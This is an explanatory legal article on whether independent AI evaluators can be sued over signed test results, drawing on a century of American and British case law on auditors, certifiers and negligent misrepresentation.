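# Legal liability for an independent evaluator's signed AI result

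## What an AI evaluator signs and how it could be sued

An independent AI evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI model, or reviews the safety practices of the company that made it, and reports the result under its own name. Firms may rely on that result when deciding whether to build products on the model. If the result is wrong and they lose money, they may seek compensation from the evaluator. Whether the evaluator is liable is mostly a question of tort law, which deals with wrongs outside contract. As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided this question for AI, but courts have decided it, not always consistently, for accountants, credit rating agencies, product certifiers and others who sign statements that strangers use.

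### The parties and the document

The developer is the company that trains and supplies the model, and it usually pays for the evaluation. An integrator builds the model into its own product and has a contract with the developer but not with the evaluator. The user is at the end of the chain and may be injured by a faulty product. A relying party is anyone who acts on the evaluator's result, whether or not the evaluator knew of them.

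Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, imagine an online news publisher in the integrator's position. It buys an AI tool that adds interactive features to its stories. Readership rises, and the editors gradually check features such as polls less closely. Then the tool attaches a poll to a report of a woman's death, asking readers to guess how she died. The supplier had known that the tool favoured controversial polls and had banned some words, but it had not retested the tool or told the publisher about the problem. (A similar case occurred in 2023, when a Microsoft-generated poll appeared beside a Guardian story and the newspaper complained of damage to its reputation.) Now suppose that an evaluator had signed a favourable result for the tool and the publisher had read it before buying. The publisher could try to sue the evaluator as well as the supplier, even though it never paid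 the evaluator.

Security reports already separate payment from risk in this way. A start-up pays for the report, but the large customer that asked to see it suffers if it is wrong. ComplianceHub.Wiki, a trade site, blames this split for poor audits.

A signed result is an evaluation finding that the evaluator issues under its name. An invented one might contain these entries:

| Entry | Content |
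|---|---|
| Model | Model M, version 4.1, with the developer's standard safety filter on |
| Test | 1,000 prompts asking for help with payment fraud |
| Score | Refused 990 of 1,000 |
| Dates | Tested 2–6 March 2026; signed 20 March 2026 |
| Conclusion | "Adequately safe for customer-service use" |
| Signer | The evaluator's name, the lead tester's name, a digital signature |

Every entry narrows what the evaluator has vouched for. The score is for version 4.1 with the filter on, so an integrator that runs version 4.2 or switches the filter off has no result for its system. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and let the finding lapse when an assumption fails. Readers tend to skip such limits. In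 IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), a security adviser complains that executives treat a SOC 2 report as a guarantee, when the auditor has vouched only for particular security controls at a company over a limited period.

### What the signature proves

A signature can mean that the evaluator issued the statement, that the file is unaltered, or that someone is accountable for the truth of its contents. Cryptography helps establish only the first two.

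To sign digitally, the evaluator runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. It combines the fingerprint with a private key, a secret number that it alone should hold, to produce the signature. A reader uses the evaluator's public key, which is mathematically paired with the private one, to check the signature against a fresh fingerprint of the file. The check fails if someone has changed a score of 890 to 990 since the signing, but it can't reveal that the evaluator itself typed 990 when its own logs record 890.

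Proof of origin also depends on the evaluator keeping its credentials secret. In March 2026 attackers stole the credentials for publishing LiteLLM, a widely used software library, and for about 40 minutes distributed two malicious versions through the genuine account. Thousands of systems installed them automatically, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki.

An evaluator's responsibility for the truth of a signed result comes from the document's wording and the law that applies to it, not from the cryptographic signature. Since 2000, US federal law has barred courts from denying a signature legal effect merely because it is electronic, so an evaluator can commit itself with a key as well as with a pen. But it can also include a disclaimer in the same file saying that it accepts no responsibility to anyone but its client, and the signature will still pass the cryptographic check.

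### Measurement and judgement

Anyone with the logs can show whether a measurement such as "refused 990 of 1,000 test prompts" is right or wrong. But two competent evaluators could read the same logs and disagree on whether the product is "adequately safe", because that is a judgement about how much failure a customer-service product can tolerate.

Courts have long allowed lawsuits over false statements of fact but have been far more reluctant to allow them over opinions. Evaluators are therefore more directly exposed to lawsuits when they report numbers than when they use adjectives. The law on what companies tell investors makes a similar distinction. Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* warns that courts may scrutinise claims about an AI system's performance as verifiable fact rather than as vague sales talk, which the law tolerates.

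A judgement can still be challenged. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements to investors, the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker omits important facts about how it reached that opinion. One of the Court's examples was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. An evaluator that signs "adequately safe" after testing only in English is in a similar position if it knows the product will serve Spanish speakers and doesn't disclose the gap. *Omnicare* interpreted a securities statute, so a court hearing a tort claim could borrow its reasoning but would not be bound by it.

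The distinction matters because a true measurement can still leave the integrator with a large loss. Ten failures in 1,000 is a failure rate of 1%, but with sampling error alone the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. That range assumes the test prompts resemble what real users send, which they may not. At a 1% rate, an integrator whose users make 50,000 such requests a month should expect around 500 failures. If one of them causes a huge loss, the integrator cannot say that the score was false. It would have to challenge the words "adequately safe", which is the harder claim.

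### Routes to liability

A contract claim is the simplest route, and it is mainly available to the developer, which hired the evaluator and can sue if the work was done badly. How much the developer could recover depends on terms that outsiders seldom see. Brundage and colleagues note that developers typically give evaluators access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts. An integrator can sue the evaluator in contract only if a court accepts that the contract was meant to benefit the integrator, or if the integrator obtained a reliance letter, in which the evaluator agrees that a named outsider may rely on the report, usually on stated terms. The integrator can also sue the developer under their own contract, but it has more reason to pursue the evaluator if the developer has gone bankrupt or has capped its liability at a few months' fees.

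To prove fraud, a claimant must show that the evaluator knew the result was false, or did not care whether it was true, and meant others to act on it. An evaluator that invents a score for a test it never ran has committed fraud, but running a test incompetently is not enough. Fraud is hard to prove, but most of the limits on who may sue do not apply to it, and a disclaimer gives the defendant little protection.

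Someone who is physically injured can sue for ordinary negligence, even if they never dealt with the defendant. Super Lawyers' *Liability and Risk Management* gives the elements as a duty to take reasonable precautions, a breach of that duty, and an injury caused by the breach. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California shopper slipped in new shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. The appeal court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligently endorsing the shoes, although the publisher had neither made nor sold them. An AI evaluator whose result helped a medical chatbot reach patients might face a similar argument. The duty is not automatic, however, and according to Corporate Compliance Insights, in AI negligence claims generally it depends on the relationship between the parties, the defendant's degree of control and the context.

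Legislatures can also create liability by statute. Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over false statements in the document a company files before selling shares to the public. They can also sue accountants and other experts who agreed to be named as having certified part of that document, which could include an evaluator that let a developer print its signed result there. The consulting firm CRA (2026) counted 87 American securities class actions over allegedly false AI-related statements between 2021 and early 2026, and found section 11 claims more common among them than in securities class actions generally. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, point out that plaintiffs can now compare the records required by state disclosure laws with what a company tells investors and customers. Statutes can also remove liability,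 as the immunity provisions in some American AI bills of 2026 would.

The remaining claim is negligent misrepresentation, which covers loss caused by relying on false information that someone supplied without reasonable care. It is the natural claim for an integrator that has lost money, has no contract with the evaluator and cannot prove dishonesty.

### The elements of negligent misrepresentation

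Many American courts start from section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1977). The Restatement is a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers. The wording differs between states, but the claimant generally has to prove six things.

The information must have been false when the evaluator gave it, such as a reported score of 990 when the logs show 890. A correct score that became outdated after the developer updated the model does not meet this requirement unless the evaluator had presented it as current.

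The evaluator must also have failed to take reasonable care. A wrong result doesn't prove this, since a careful test can miss things. Courts usually judge care by what a competent member of the profession would have done, but AI evaluation has no universally accepted standards, so each side would probably bring experts who disagree about what was required. An evaluator could also argue that the developer misled it. In the audits that Brundage and colleagues place at the lower levels of assurance, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company under review.

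The next requirement is a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards this claimant in particular. Under section 552, the claimant must belong to a limited group that the evaluator meant to guide, or knew its client meant to guide, and must have suffered the loss in the kind of transaction the evaluator had in mind. If the developer told the evaluator that three named banks were waiting for the result before signing, those banks have a good argument that the evaluator owed them a duty, while a firm that found the file on a website has a much weaker one. Judges have disagreed about how far this duty extends since at least *Ultramares*, a 1931 New York case about an auditor's certificate.

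The integrator must then show justified reliance, meaning that it acted on the result and that doing so was reasonable. A firm that never opened the report fails this test, and so, most likely, does one that launched a product on version 4.2 using a result for version 4.1. Reliance is also hard to call reasonable if the report carried a disclaimer warning against it. A disclaimer also helps the evaluator argue that it owed the integrator no duty, because it is evidence that the evaluator never meant to guide outsiders.

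Causation requires both that the integrator would have acted differently had it known the truth and that the problem the evaluator misreported led to the loss. If the evaluator overstated the model's resistance to fraud prompts, but the integrator's product failed because of a server outage, the false score did not cause the loss.

Finally, the claimant must have suffered a loss. Section 552 and its companion provisions cover what the claimant lost by relying on the information, but do not put it in the position it would have been in had the information been true. An integrator might recover the cost of withdrawing its product and refunding customers, but probably not the profits a safer model would have earned.

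### Why courts restrict claims for financial loss

An integrator's losses are likely to be pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. Courts in the United States and Britain are wary of awarding damages for such loss when carelessness caused it. In the English case of *Spartan Steel* (1973), contractors digging up a road cut the power cable to a factory that was melting steel. The factory recovered £368 for the metal that spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It recovered none of the £1,767 it would have made on four further melts, which it could not start without power. The same careless act caused that loss, but the loss did not follow from damage to the factory's property.

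Judges worry mainly that a false statement can harm many more people than a physical accident such as a falling crate, because any number of firms can copy it and act on it for free and without the speaker's knowledge. Suppose an evaluator charges $200,000 for a test and publishes the result. If 500 integrators rely on it and each loses $1 million, the evaluator faces claims of $500 million, or 2,500 times its fee. It could not have set a fee to cover that risk, because it could not know how many integrators there would be. Judges also reason that businesses such as integrators can protect themselves by asking the developer for a warranty, buying insurance, or paying for their own tests.

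That second reason is weaker for AI. Much of what an evaluator sees is confidential, so an integrator often cannot repeat the test at any price, and a small firm has little power to get a warranty from a large developer. The worry about scale is also weaker when the evaluator knew who was waiting for its result. In much of the case law on auditors, rating agencies and certifiers, courts try to identify the claimants to whom these objections do not apply.

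### Claims up to December 2026

In *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications policy, asked whether auditors should answer for faulty AI audits only to their clients or also as "public fiduciaries". It left AI liability to courts, agencies and legislatures. In its comments to NTIA, The Future Society objected that absolute liability for auditors would wrongly assume that they can detect novel risks. It favoured sharing liability among developers, deployers and auditors, and warned of "liability-washing", in which a company commissions an audit to escape responsibility. Other commenters wanted legal protection for researchers, and perhaps for some auditors, who evaluate AI systems in good faith.

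Since then plaintiffs have mostly sued developers. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 on the theory that it misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, a point Neely (2026) stresses in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which the fund and three other organisations drafted that November, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies as defendants, but no evaluator. Government testers have also been sued, and Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, links that suit to complaints that the agencies reveal little about their methods. That suit is quite different from one in which a firm seeks money because it trusted a test result.

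The nearest case is *White and Beltran v. Mercor*, filed in a Texas federal court in April 2026. The plaintiffs are contractors for Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce AI training data. Mercor lost data after the attack on LiteLLM, which is made by BerriAI. BerriAI had displayed two security certifications obtained through a compliance firm called Delve, and the contractors are suing all three companies. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki's account of the complaint, they allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 compliance reports from identical templates, and that the auditors' conclusions were written before customers had supplied any evidence. These allegations are unproven.

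The parties form a similar chain, with Delve roughly in the evaluator's place, BerriAI in the developer's, Mercor in the integrator's and the contractors as the injured users. But the certificates covered security controls, not model behavior, and the integrator is a defendant here, not a claimant. The conduct the contractors describe is also closer to fraud than to careless testing. If they did argue negligent misrepresentation, they would have difficulty showing reliance, because BerriAI showed the certificates to firms that used its software and it is not obvious that any contractor saw them. They would also need to show that an honest audit would have prevented the theft of a publishing credential. Delve could dispute that it was the signer, since IANS reports Delve's position that customers are free to choose their own auditors. No ruling on the claims against Delve had come to light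 by early December 2026.

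## American accountants: from Ultramares to Bily

Auditors have faced this kind of claim for about a century. A company pays an accounting firm to check its financial statements, the firm signs an opinion on them, and banks and investors who paid nothing for the opinion act on it. When the company collapses, it usually has no money left, so the banks and investors sue the accountants. American judges have developed three main tests for deciding who may sue, and their disagreement goes back to two opinions by the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo.

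### The weighers and the beans

In 1918 a merchant sold 905 bags of beans, priced by weight, to Glanzer Brothers. The seller hired professional weighers, told them who the buyers were and asked them to send the buyers a copy of the result. The weighers certified 228,380 pounds. Glanzer Brothers paid for that weight, but when they tried to resell the beans, they found that the true weight was 11,854 pounds less and that they had overpaid by $1,261.26. A lower court told them to pursue the seller because they had no contract with the weighers.

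New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, disagreed. Cardozo (1922) based the decision in *Glanzer v. Shepard* on the fact that the buyers' use of the certificate was "the end and aim of the transaction". The weighers knew who had bought the beans and that the buyers would pay according to the certificate. Cardozo compared them to a surgeon who sets a child's arm badly and is liable to the child even though the father pays the bill. He contrasted them with a lawyer who certifies title to land for a client without knowing who else will see the certificate.

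The case's limited scale also made it easy. It involved one buyer and one shipment, and the overpayment could not exceed the price of the beans.

### Thirty-two copies of a balance sheet

Fred Stern & Co. borrowed heavily to import rubber. In February 1924 its auditors, Touche, Niven & Co., certified a balance sheet that showed a net worth of about $1.07 million. They knew Stern would show it to banks, creditors and investors as the need arose, and they supplied 32 numbered copies, each certified as an original. Nobody told them who would receive the copies or for what deals. Stern was in fact insolvent, and its managers had falsified the books to hide it.

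One copy went to Ultramares, a factor (a firm that lends against the money a business's customers owe it). The auditors had never heard it mentioned as a possible lender. Ultramares had done only small cash deals with Stern before, and it refused to lend without a certified balance sheet. It then made a series of loans. The last three, in December 1924, totaled $165,000. Stern was bankrupt by 2 January 1925.

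The audit had been poor. A junior accountant named Siess had just totalled the December sales on credit when a Stern employee wrote another $706,843.07 in fictitious sales beneath his figure. Siess included them, supposing they would be checked later, and the evidence suggested that they never were. The 17 invoices behind the entry had no shipping numbers or customer order numbers. The auditors had other warnings too. They had found errors of $303,863 in an inventory that Stern put at $347,219, and had learned that Stern had pledged the same customer debts to as many as four banks at once.

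In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, the Court of Appeals overturned a jury's award of $187,576.32 to Ultramares for negligence. Cardozo (1931) accepted that the jury could reasonably find the audit careless, but held that the auditors had owed Ultramares no duty to be careful. Otherwise, he reasoned, a single blunder could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

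This is the indeterminate-liability argument. Unlike the weighers, the auditors could not tell how much money people would lend on the balance sheet, how long it would circulate or who would see it. Cardozo also thought the audit was mainly for Stern's own use in running its business, whereas the weighing had been mainly for the buyers.

He also reasoned that if everyone who saw a certificate could sue for carelessness, almost everyone who could sue for fraud would no longer have to prove dishonesty, and a long line of decisions requiring that proof would have been pointless. The same duty would fall on lawyers who certify that bonds are valid and on companies that insure title to land. He thought a change that large was for the legislature. He also doubted that a businessman who gets a certificate free, as one of many possible investors, expects anything beyond honesty. That point fits the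 facts badly, since Ultramares had made the certificate a condition of lending.

### Why the fraud claim survived

The auditors certified that the balance sheet agreed with Stern's accounts. In the same certificate, they gave their opinion that the balance sheet presented a true and correct view of Stern's finances.

In Ultramares, the auditors certified, as a fact within their own knowledge, that the balance sheet agreed with the company's accounts. Under New York law, a person who claims to know something without knowing it commits fraud if it turns out to be false, even if they sincerely believe it. A jury could find that nobody had compared the added $706,843 with the underlying records, and so that the auditors had certified an agreement they had never checked. The auditors said they had sampled about 200 invoices, but they did not claim that the sample included any of the 17 suspicious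 ones. Cardozo thought sampling was probably adequate for sales that Stern had recorded in the normal way, but it could not show whether the $706,843 entry reflected any sales.

The second statement was an opinion, but an expert who gives an opinion without genuinely believing it also commits fraud, and a jury may infer from gross carelessness that the expert did not believe it. The trial judge had dismissed the fraud claim without putting it to the jury, so the Court of Appeals ordered a new trial on it. The auditors did not need to know of Ultramares to be liable to it for fraud, provided they had realised Stern would show the certificate to businesses like it.

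### New York's later test

The Court of Appeals restated its position half a century later. Jasen (1985), in *Credit Alliance Corp. v. Arthur Andersen & Co*, set three requirements for an outsider suing accountants for negligence:

1. The accountants knew that their report was for a particular purpose.
2. They knew of a particular party who was meant to rely on it for that purpose.
3. They did something that linked them to that party and showed that they understood its reliance.

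The court decided two appeals together, and their different outcomes show how important the third requirement is. In one, finance companies had lent to L. B. Smith after reading financial statements audited by Arthur Andersen, and Smith had defaulted on several million dollars. The lenders alleged that Andersen knew, or should have known, that Smith was showing them the audit. They lost because they did not allege that Andersen had done the audit for the purpose of those loans or had ever dealt with the lenders. In the other, European American Bank alleged that the auditors, Strauhs & Kaye, knew it was their client's main lender, met its staff throughout the loan and personally assured them of the value of the client's inventory and accounts receivable. The court let that claim proceed.

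A little contact with auditors is not enough to make them liable to a lender. In *Security Pacific v. Peat Marwick* (1992), the lender had telephoned the auditors about their work and claimed losses of at least $8 million, but the court dismissed its case. Hancock dissented, complaining that the majority had erected "one of the most forbidding legal barriers in the country".

The linking requirement is hard to justify on Cardozo's own reasoning. In *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co*, California's chief justice, Lucas (1992), pointed out that an auditor who knows exactly which lender and loan its work is for, and so knows the size of the risk, can apparently still escape liability in New York by having no dealings with the lender. The New York judges had given no reason for requiring such dealings. One possible reason is that meetings and letters leave a record, so they may be easier to prove than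 what an auditor privately knew.

### Section 552 and the limited group

Section 552 allows claims only from a limited group of intended users, and only over the kind of transaction the accountant had in mind or a substantially similar one. The accountant need not have had any contact with the claimant or know the claimant's name.

The Restatement illustrates the limits with invented cases, several of which Lucas summarises. If a client tells its auditor that it needs the audit to get a $50,000 bank loan, the auditor owes a duty to whichever bank makes the loan, even if the client named no bank or named a different one. But if the auditor agreed to do the work on the express understanding that only one named bank would see it, other lenders cannot sue. A supplier that was going to sell the client goods on credit but instead bought a controlling stake in it cannot sue either, because buying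 the stake is a different and much larger risk. An auditor that does a routine annual audit for no stated purpose generally owes outsiders no duty, even though it knows that companies show such audits to lenders.

The idea behind these results is that how many people will rely on an audit, and for how much, usually matters far more to the auditor than which bank is lending. An auditor that knows a stranger is considering a $10 million investment can charge more, do more work or turn the job down. It cannot make those choices for uses that nobody has described to it.

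The line is imprecise. William Prosser, who led the drafting, admitted in 1965 that he was not entirely satisfied with the wording and invited anyone who could improve it to do so.

### Foreseeable users in New Jersey

Harry and Barry Rosenblum sold their New Jersey catalogue-showroom businesses to Giant Stores, a discount chain, in 1972 and took payment in Giant's shares. Touche Ross, the successor to the firm in *Ultramares*, had audited Giant's accounts and found them fair. But Giant had recorded assets it did not own and left out large debts. The fraud came to light in early 1973, Giant filed for bankruptcy that September, and the shares were worthless.

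The Rosenblums had some evidence of contact with the auditors. A Touche partner attended some of the merger discussions and, they alleged, predicted a very strong year for Giant, though he denied making the prediction. But the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld their claim on a much broader ground. Schreiber (1983), in *Rosenblum v. Adler*, saw no reason to treat careless auditors differently from careless manufacturers. He argued against *Ultramares* by quoting Cardozo's own 1916 opinion in *MacPherson v. Buick*. Cardozo had allowed a driver to sue a car maker without having a contract with it, reasoning that a manufacturer who sells to a dealer invites the dealer's customers to use the car. In *Ultramares* Cardozo had distinguished that case because a car is a physical danger and a certificate is only words.

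Under the New Jersey test, an auditor owed a duty to anyone it should reasonably have foreseen receiving the statements from the company for a proper business purpose. The court expected auditors to work more thoroughly, insure themselves and pass much of the cost on to their clients. But an investor who got the audit from somewhere other than the company normally could not sue. Lucas found this limit arbitrary, since such investors are just as foreseeable and the auditor cannot control whom the company sends the report to.

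The rule lasted twelve years, until the New Jersey legislature replaced it in 1995 with a statute close to New York's test. Under the statute, the accountant must generally have known that the particular claimant intended to rely on the work, and must have directly expressed that understanding to the claimant.

The three tests give different answers in ordinary situations. Each row below assumes the audit was careless and shows whether the auditor owed the lender or investor a duty under each test.

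| What the auditor knew or did | New York | Section 552 | *Rosenblum* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the lender repeatedly to discuss the audit and the loan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knew which bank would rely and for which loan, but had no dealings with it | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Knew that the audit was for a bank loan of a stated size, but not which bank | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did a routine annual audit, which the client then showed to a bank | No | No | Yes |
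| Did a routine annual audit, which an investor got from a broker | No | No | Usually no |

### Osborne Computer and the California compromise

Osborne Computer Corporation, founded in 1980, made the first portable personal computer for the mass market. By late 1982 its sales were $10 million a month. It planned to offer shares to the public in 1983. To cover its costs until then, it raised money from investors, who received rights to buy shares cheaply. Robert Bily, one of its directors, separately bought 37,500 shares from the founder for $1.5 million.

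In February 1983 Osborne's auditor, Arthur Young, gave an unqualified opinion on accounts that showed a profit of $69,000 on sales of more than $68 million, and delivered 100 printed copies of the opinion to the company. The investors' expert later identified more than 40 deficiencies in the audit and concluded that the company had lost over $3 million. A senior auditor at Arthur Young had found $1.3 million in unrecorded liabilities and suggested warning the board about weak accounting controls, but his superiors did not warn it. Osborne then had trouble producing its new model, sales of IBM's competing machine grew quickly, and Osborne was bankrupt by September.

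After a 13-week trial, the jury rejected the claims of fraud and negligent misrepresentation but found Arthur Young professionally negligent. It awarded about $4.3 million, roughly three quarters of what the investors had put in. The trial judge had told the jury that accountants owe a duty to anyone who reasonably and foreseeably relies on their audit, as a California appeals court had held in 1986. The California Supreme Court rejected that rule by five votes to two and overturned the award.

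Lucas gave three reasons. The first was that liability to every foreseeable user would be out of proportion to the auditor's fault. The client writes the accounts, supplies the information and decides who sees the report, yet when the client fails, the auditor is often the only defendant with money. An audit opinion also depends on judgement at every stage, unlike the weight of a load of beans, which anyone can check. And the link between the opinion and the loss may be weak. These investors were insiders and venture capitalists hoping for a quick profit from a famous company, and Lucas doubted that a $3 million loss would have stopped them from investing.

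Second, lenders and investors can protect themselves by contract. They can check the figures, commission their own audit, ask for security or better terms, or insist that the auditor deal with them directly, which may give them a right to sue.

Lucas's third reason was that more liability would probably not improve audits. If investors sue whenever a company collapses, however good the audit was, an auditor gains little from extra care. It may instead raise its fees or refuse young companies, which fail more often.

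The court let only the client sue over a careless audit as such, but it let outsiders within section 552's limits sue over a false statement in the report. Lucas treated an audit opinion as a statement of fact for this purpose, because the auditor offers it as an expert and means it to be taken seriously. An auditor counts as intending to influence a transaction if it knows with substantial certainty that the claimant, or a particular class that includes the claimant, will rely on the report in that transaction. This did not help Bily, because the jury had already rejected his misrepresentation claim under instructions more generous than the new rule. The other investors could continue only by arguing that Arthur Young had aided a fraud by the company.

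### The dissent on deterrence

Justice Kennard, dissenting in *Bily*, thought the majority had misunderstood who needs a careful audit. A company wants a favourable opinion to satisfy its lenders and investors, and it pays the auditor and decides whether to rehire it. If the opinion is wrongly favourable, the company may have lost nothing and have no reason to complain, while outsiders have lost money. If those outsiders cannot sue, Kennard argued, an auditor that knows nothing specific about its client's plans can be careless with almost no risk.

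She also thought that section 552 rewards auditors for not knowing their clients' plans. Arthur Young knew that Osborne needed capital, had discussed a share offering with it, and had been asked for 100 copies of the audit, more than Osborne would need for internal use. Arthur Young escaped liability because Osborne had apparently not told it about the particular deals. An auditor could get the same protection by asking its clients not to disclose their plans.

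Kennard denied that liability to foreseeable users would be limitless. Accounts go out of date within a few years, the sums at stake depend on how much the company can borrow or raise, and every claimant has to prove reliance. An appeal court had already thrown out one *Bily* plaintiff's award because he had never read the audit report. If the exposure was still too great, a legislature could cap it at a percentage of the client's reported net worth. Auditors could also restrict in writing who was entitled to rely on their report, though she observed that they would rather not, because a restricted report is worth less to the client. She called an assurance without legal recourse "essentially a hoax" and thought auditors should not profit from outsiders' trust while refusing liability to them.

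Neither side had much evidence. Lucas said that nobody had shown him data linking wider liability to better audits, but his own prediction that audits would become more expensive and scarcer came from legal commentators. Kennard asked whether section 11 of the Securities Act, under which investors need not prove negligence, had made accountants refuse to certify share offerings, and answered that the court did not know. She inferred that the wider liability rules were tolerable because legislatures had not repealed them, but New Jersey's legislature repealed its rule three years later. Section 11 caps damages at the value of the offering, so an auditor knows the maximum in advance. The comparison therefore supports the cap she suggested better than the uncapped California rule she wanted to keep.

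Her argument about incentives is stronger than her evidence. When the client benefits from a false result, a duty owed only to the client gives the auditor little reason to be careful. Section 552 partly fixes this by extending the duty to outsiders, but only those whose plans someone has described to the auditor.

### The tests in use in 2026

Section 552 is still the most widely used test. In 1992 Lucas counted at least 17 state and federal decisions that endorsed it. At least nine states required a contract or something close to one, and only three, New Jersey, Wisconsin and Mississippi, had accepted foreseeability. New Jersey has since abandoned it. Massachusetts rejected foreseeability and adopted section 552 in *Nycal v. KPMG* (1998), which is reproduced in *Economic Harm*, a set of Harvard teaching materials. Acoba, an appeal judge in Hawaii, had applied the section to audit reports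 in 1997. New York keeps its linking requirement, and some other states have written their own limits into statutes, so whether an audit creates a duty can depend on the state.

States that apply section 552 can disagree about how limited a "limited group" must be. In *Marcus Brothers v. Price Waterhouse* (1999), the North Carolina Supreme Court let a textile supplier that had sold goods on credit sue the auditor of its failed customer. The Journal of Accountancy reported that the auditor had not known this supplier was relying on the accounts. The Texas Supreme Court took a stricter view in 2010. According to Lexplug's *Grant Thornton LLP v. Prospect High Income Fund*, it held that unknown potential investors who read a publicly filed audit are not a limited group.

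In 2020 the American Law Institute published a volume on liability for economic harm in its Third Restatement. The volume's main target was a broader doctrine, the "economic loss rule", which many courts had described as a general ban on negligence claims for purely financial loss. The phrase had appeared in fewer than 30 American cases before 1985 and in more than 5,000 by 2015, according to *The Economic Loss Rule*, which Farnsworth wrote while he was the volume's reporter, or chief drafter. He thought courts had recited the ban without asking what it was for, then had to make exceptions for professionals, misrepresentation and fishermen.

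The new Restatement confines the rule to carelessness in negotiating or performing a contract between the two parties to the lawsuit. Elsewhere, a court is supposed to ask whether there is a specific reason to refuse the claim. Farnsworth gives two reasons: the parties could have dealt with the risk by contract, or the defendant would face indeterminate liability. Neither normally prevents a claim by someone who reasonably relied on the defendant's work when the defendant's purpose was to give them something to rely on. In his example, a company hires an accountant in order to persuade you to buy its shares and sends you the favourable report. If the accountant was careless and you lose your money, you can sue the accountant. But if a town hires a consultant to inspect a builder's work and the consultant wrongly condemns it, the builder cannot sue the consultant for the cost of redoing it,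 because the report was for the town's guidance.

Section 5 of the new Restatement changes little for auditors in practice. It keeps section 552's limits to a limited group and an intended transaction, and no state court has to follow it. It is mainly useful to a claimant when the defendant argues that negligence law does not cover financial loss at all.

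## British audit reports: limited duty, disclaimers and named signatures

American courts have mostly argued about who may sue a careless auditor. In 1990, Britain's highest court ruled that auditors owe a duty to a fairly narrow group, and lawyers there have since argued more about whether an auditor can avoid even that duty by adding a disclaimer to the report.

### A bank reference "without responsibility"

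Hedley Byrne was an advertising agency that booked space for Easipower, a maker of electric blankets. If Easipower did not pay, the agency had to pay the media companies itself. In August 1958, worried about Easipower's finances, the agency asked its own bank to find out whether the company was good for £8,000 to £9,000. The bank telephoned Easipower's bank, Heller & Partners, and asked for an answer in confidence and without responsibility on Heller's part. Heller replied, without charge, that Easipower was respectable and good for its normal business.

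The agency kept its bookings, Easipower went into liquidation a few months later, and the agency lost about £15,000. *The Unexplored Contract and Insolvency Law Dimensions of Hedley Byrne v Heller* (2023) reports that Easipower's overdraft with Heller stood at £53,865 on the day of the reference. Heller held security for the debt and recovered all of it with interest.

In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that someone with a special skill can owe a duty of care to a person who relies on their information, even without a contract or a fee. Until then, English law had generally refused damages for financial loss caused by a careless statement unless the parties had a contract or a special relationship of trust. Lord Devlin, one of the judges, thought the results absurd. *Banker's Liability for Negligent Reference* quotes his example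 of a doctor who carelessly tells a healthy patient to give up work. The patient could recover damages for his lost livelihood if he had paid the doctor half a guinea, but not if the treatment had been free.

Lord Devlin based the duty on the speaker's voluntary acceptance of responsibility for the information. The agency therefore had to lose, because Heller could not have accepted responsibility for the reference while stating that it accepted none. The disclaimer prevented the duty from arising, rather than only limiting the damages Heller had to pay.

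The agency had sued on the advice of a leading barrister, Gerald Gardiner, who wanted the courts to recognise this kind of claim. He predicted that the agency would lose twice and then win in the House of Lords, but it lost there too and had to pay heavy costs. The 2023 article suggests that the disclaimer may have made it easier for the judges to create the new liability, because the defendant did not have to pay for breaking a rule that had not existed when it made its statement.

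### The takeover of Fidelity

The leading case on auditors is the House of Lords' *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Fidelity, a listed maker of electrical goods, announced disappointing profits in May 1984, and its share price fell from 143p in March to 63p by early June. Caparo began buying the shares and bought many more after Fidelity sent its audited accounts to shareholders on 12 June, reaching 29.9% by early July. It then bid for the rest, eventually at 125p a share, and took over the company.

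Fidelity's accounts showed a pre-tax profit of about £1.3 million, but Caparo alleged that the company had lost more than £400,000. It sued two directors for fraud and the auditors, Touche Ross, for negligence. Caparo argued that the auditors should have realised that a company with a collapsing share price was likely to attract a takeover bid and that the bidder would read the accounts. The courts assumed that Caparo's allegations were true and decided only whether Touche Ross had owed it a duty of care.

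The Court of Appeal held by a majority that the auditors owed a duty to Caparo as an existing shareholder, but not as an outside investor. The House of Lords held that they owed Caparo no duty in either capacity.

*Caparo* did not create a universal three-part test for a duty of care, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Robinson v. West Yorkshire Police* (2018), although lawyers often summarise it as one. In that summary, the harm must have been foreseeable, the parties must have had a sufficiently close relationship ("proximity"), and it must be fair, just and reasonable to impose the duty. Lord Bridge, who gave the main opinion in *Caparo*, called proximity and fairness little more than convenient labels, and preferred to develop the law by comparing new situations with decided cases. A British judge hearing a claim against an AI evaluator would therefore probably start with the cases on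 auditors, surveyors and bankers.

Lord Oliver's opinion in *Caparo* gives more practical guidance on careless statements. A duty typically exists if the adviser knows what the advice is for, and knows that it will reach the claimant, or an identifiable group that includes the claimant, for that purpose. The adviser must also know that the claimant is likely to act on it without independent inquiries, and the claimant must then have done so and lost money.

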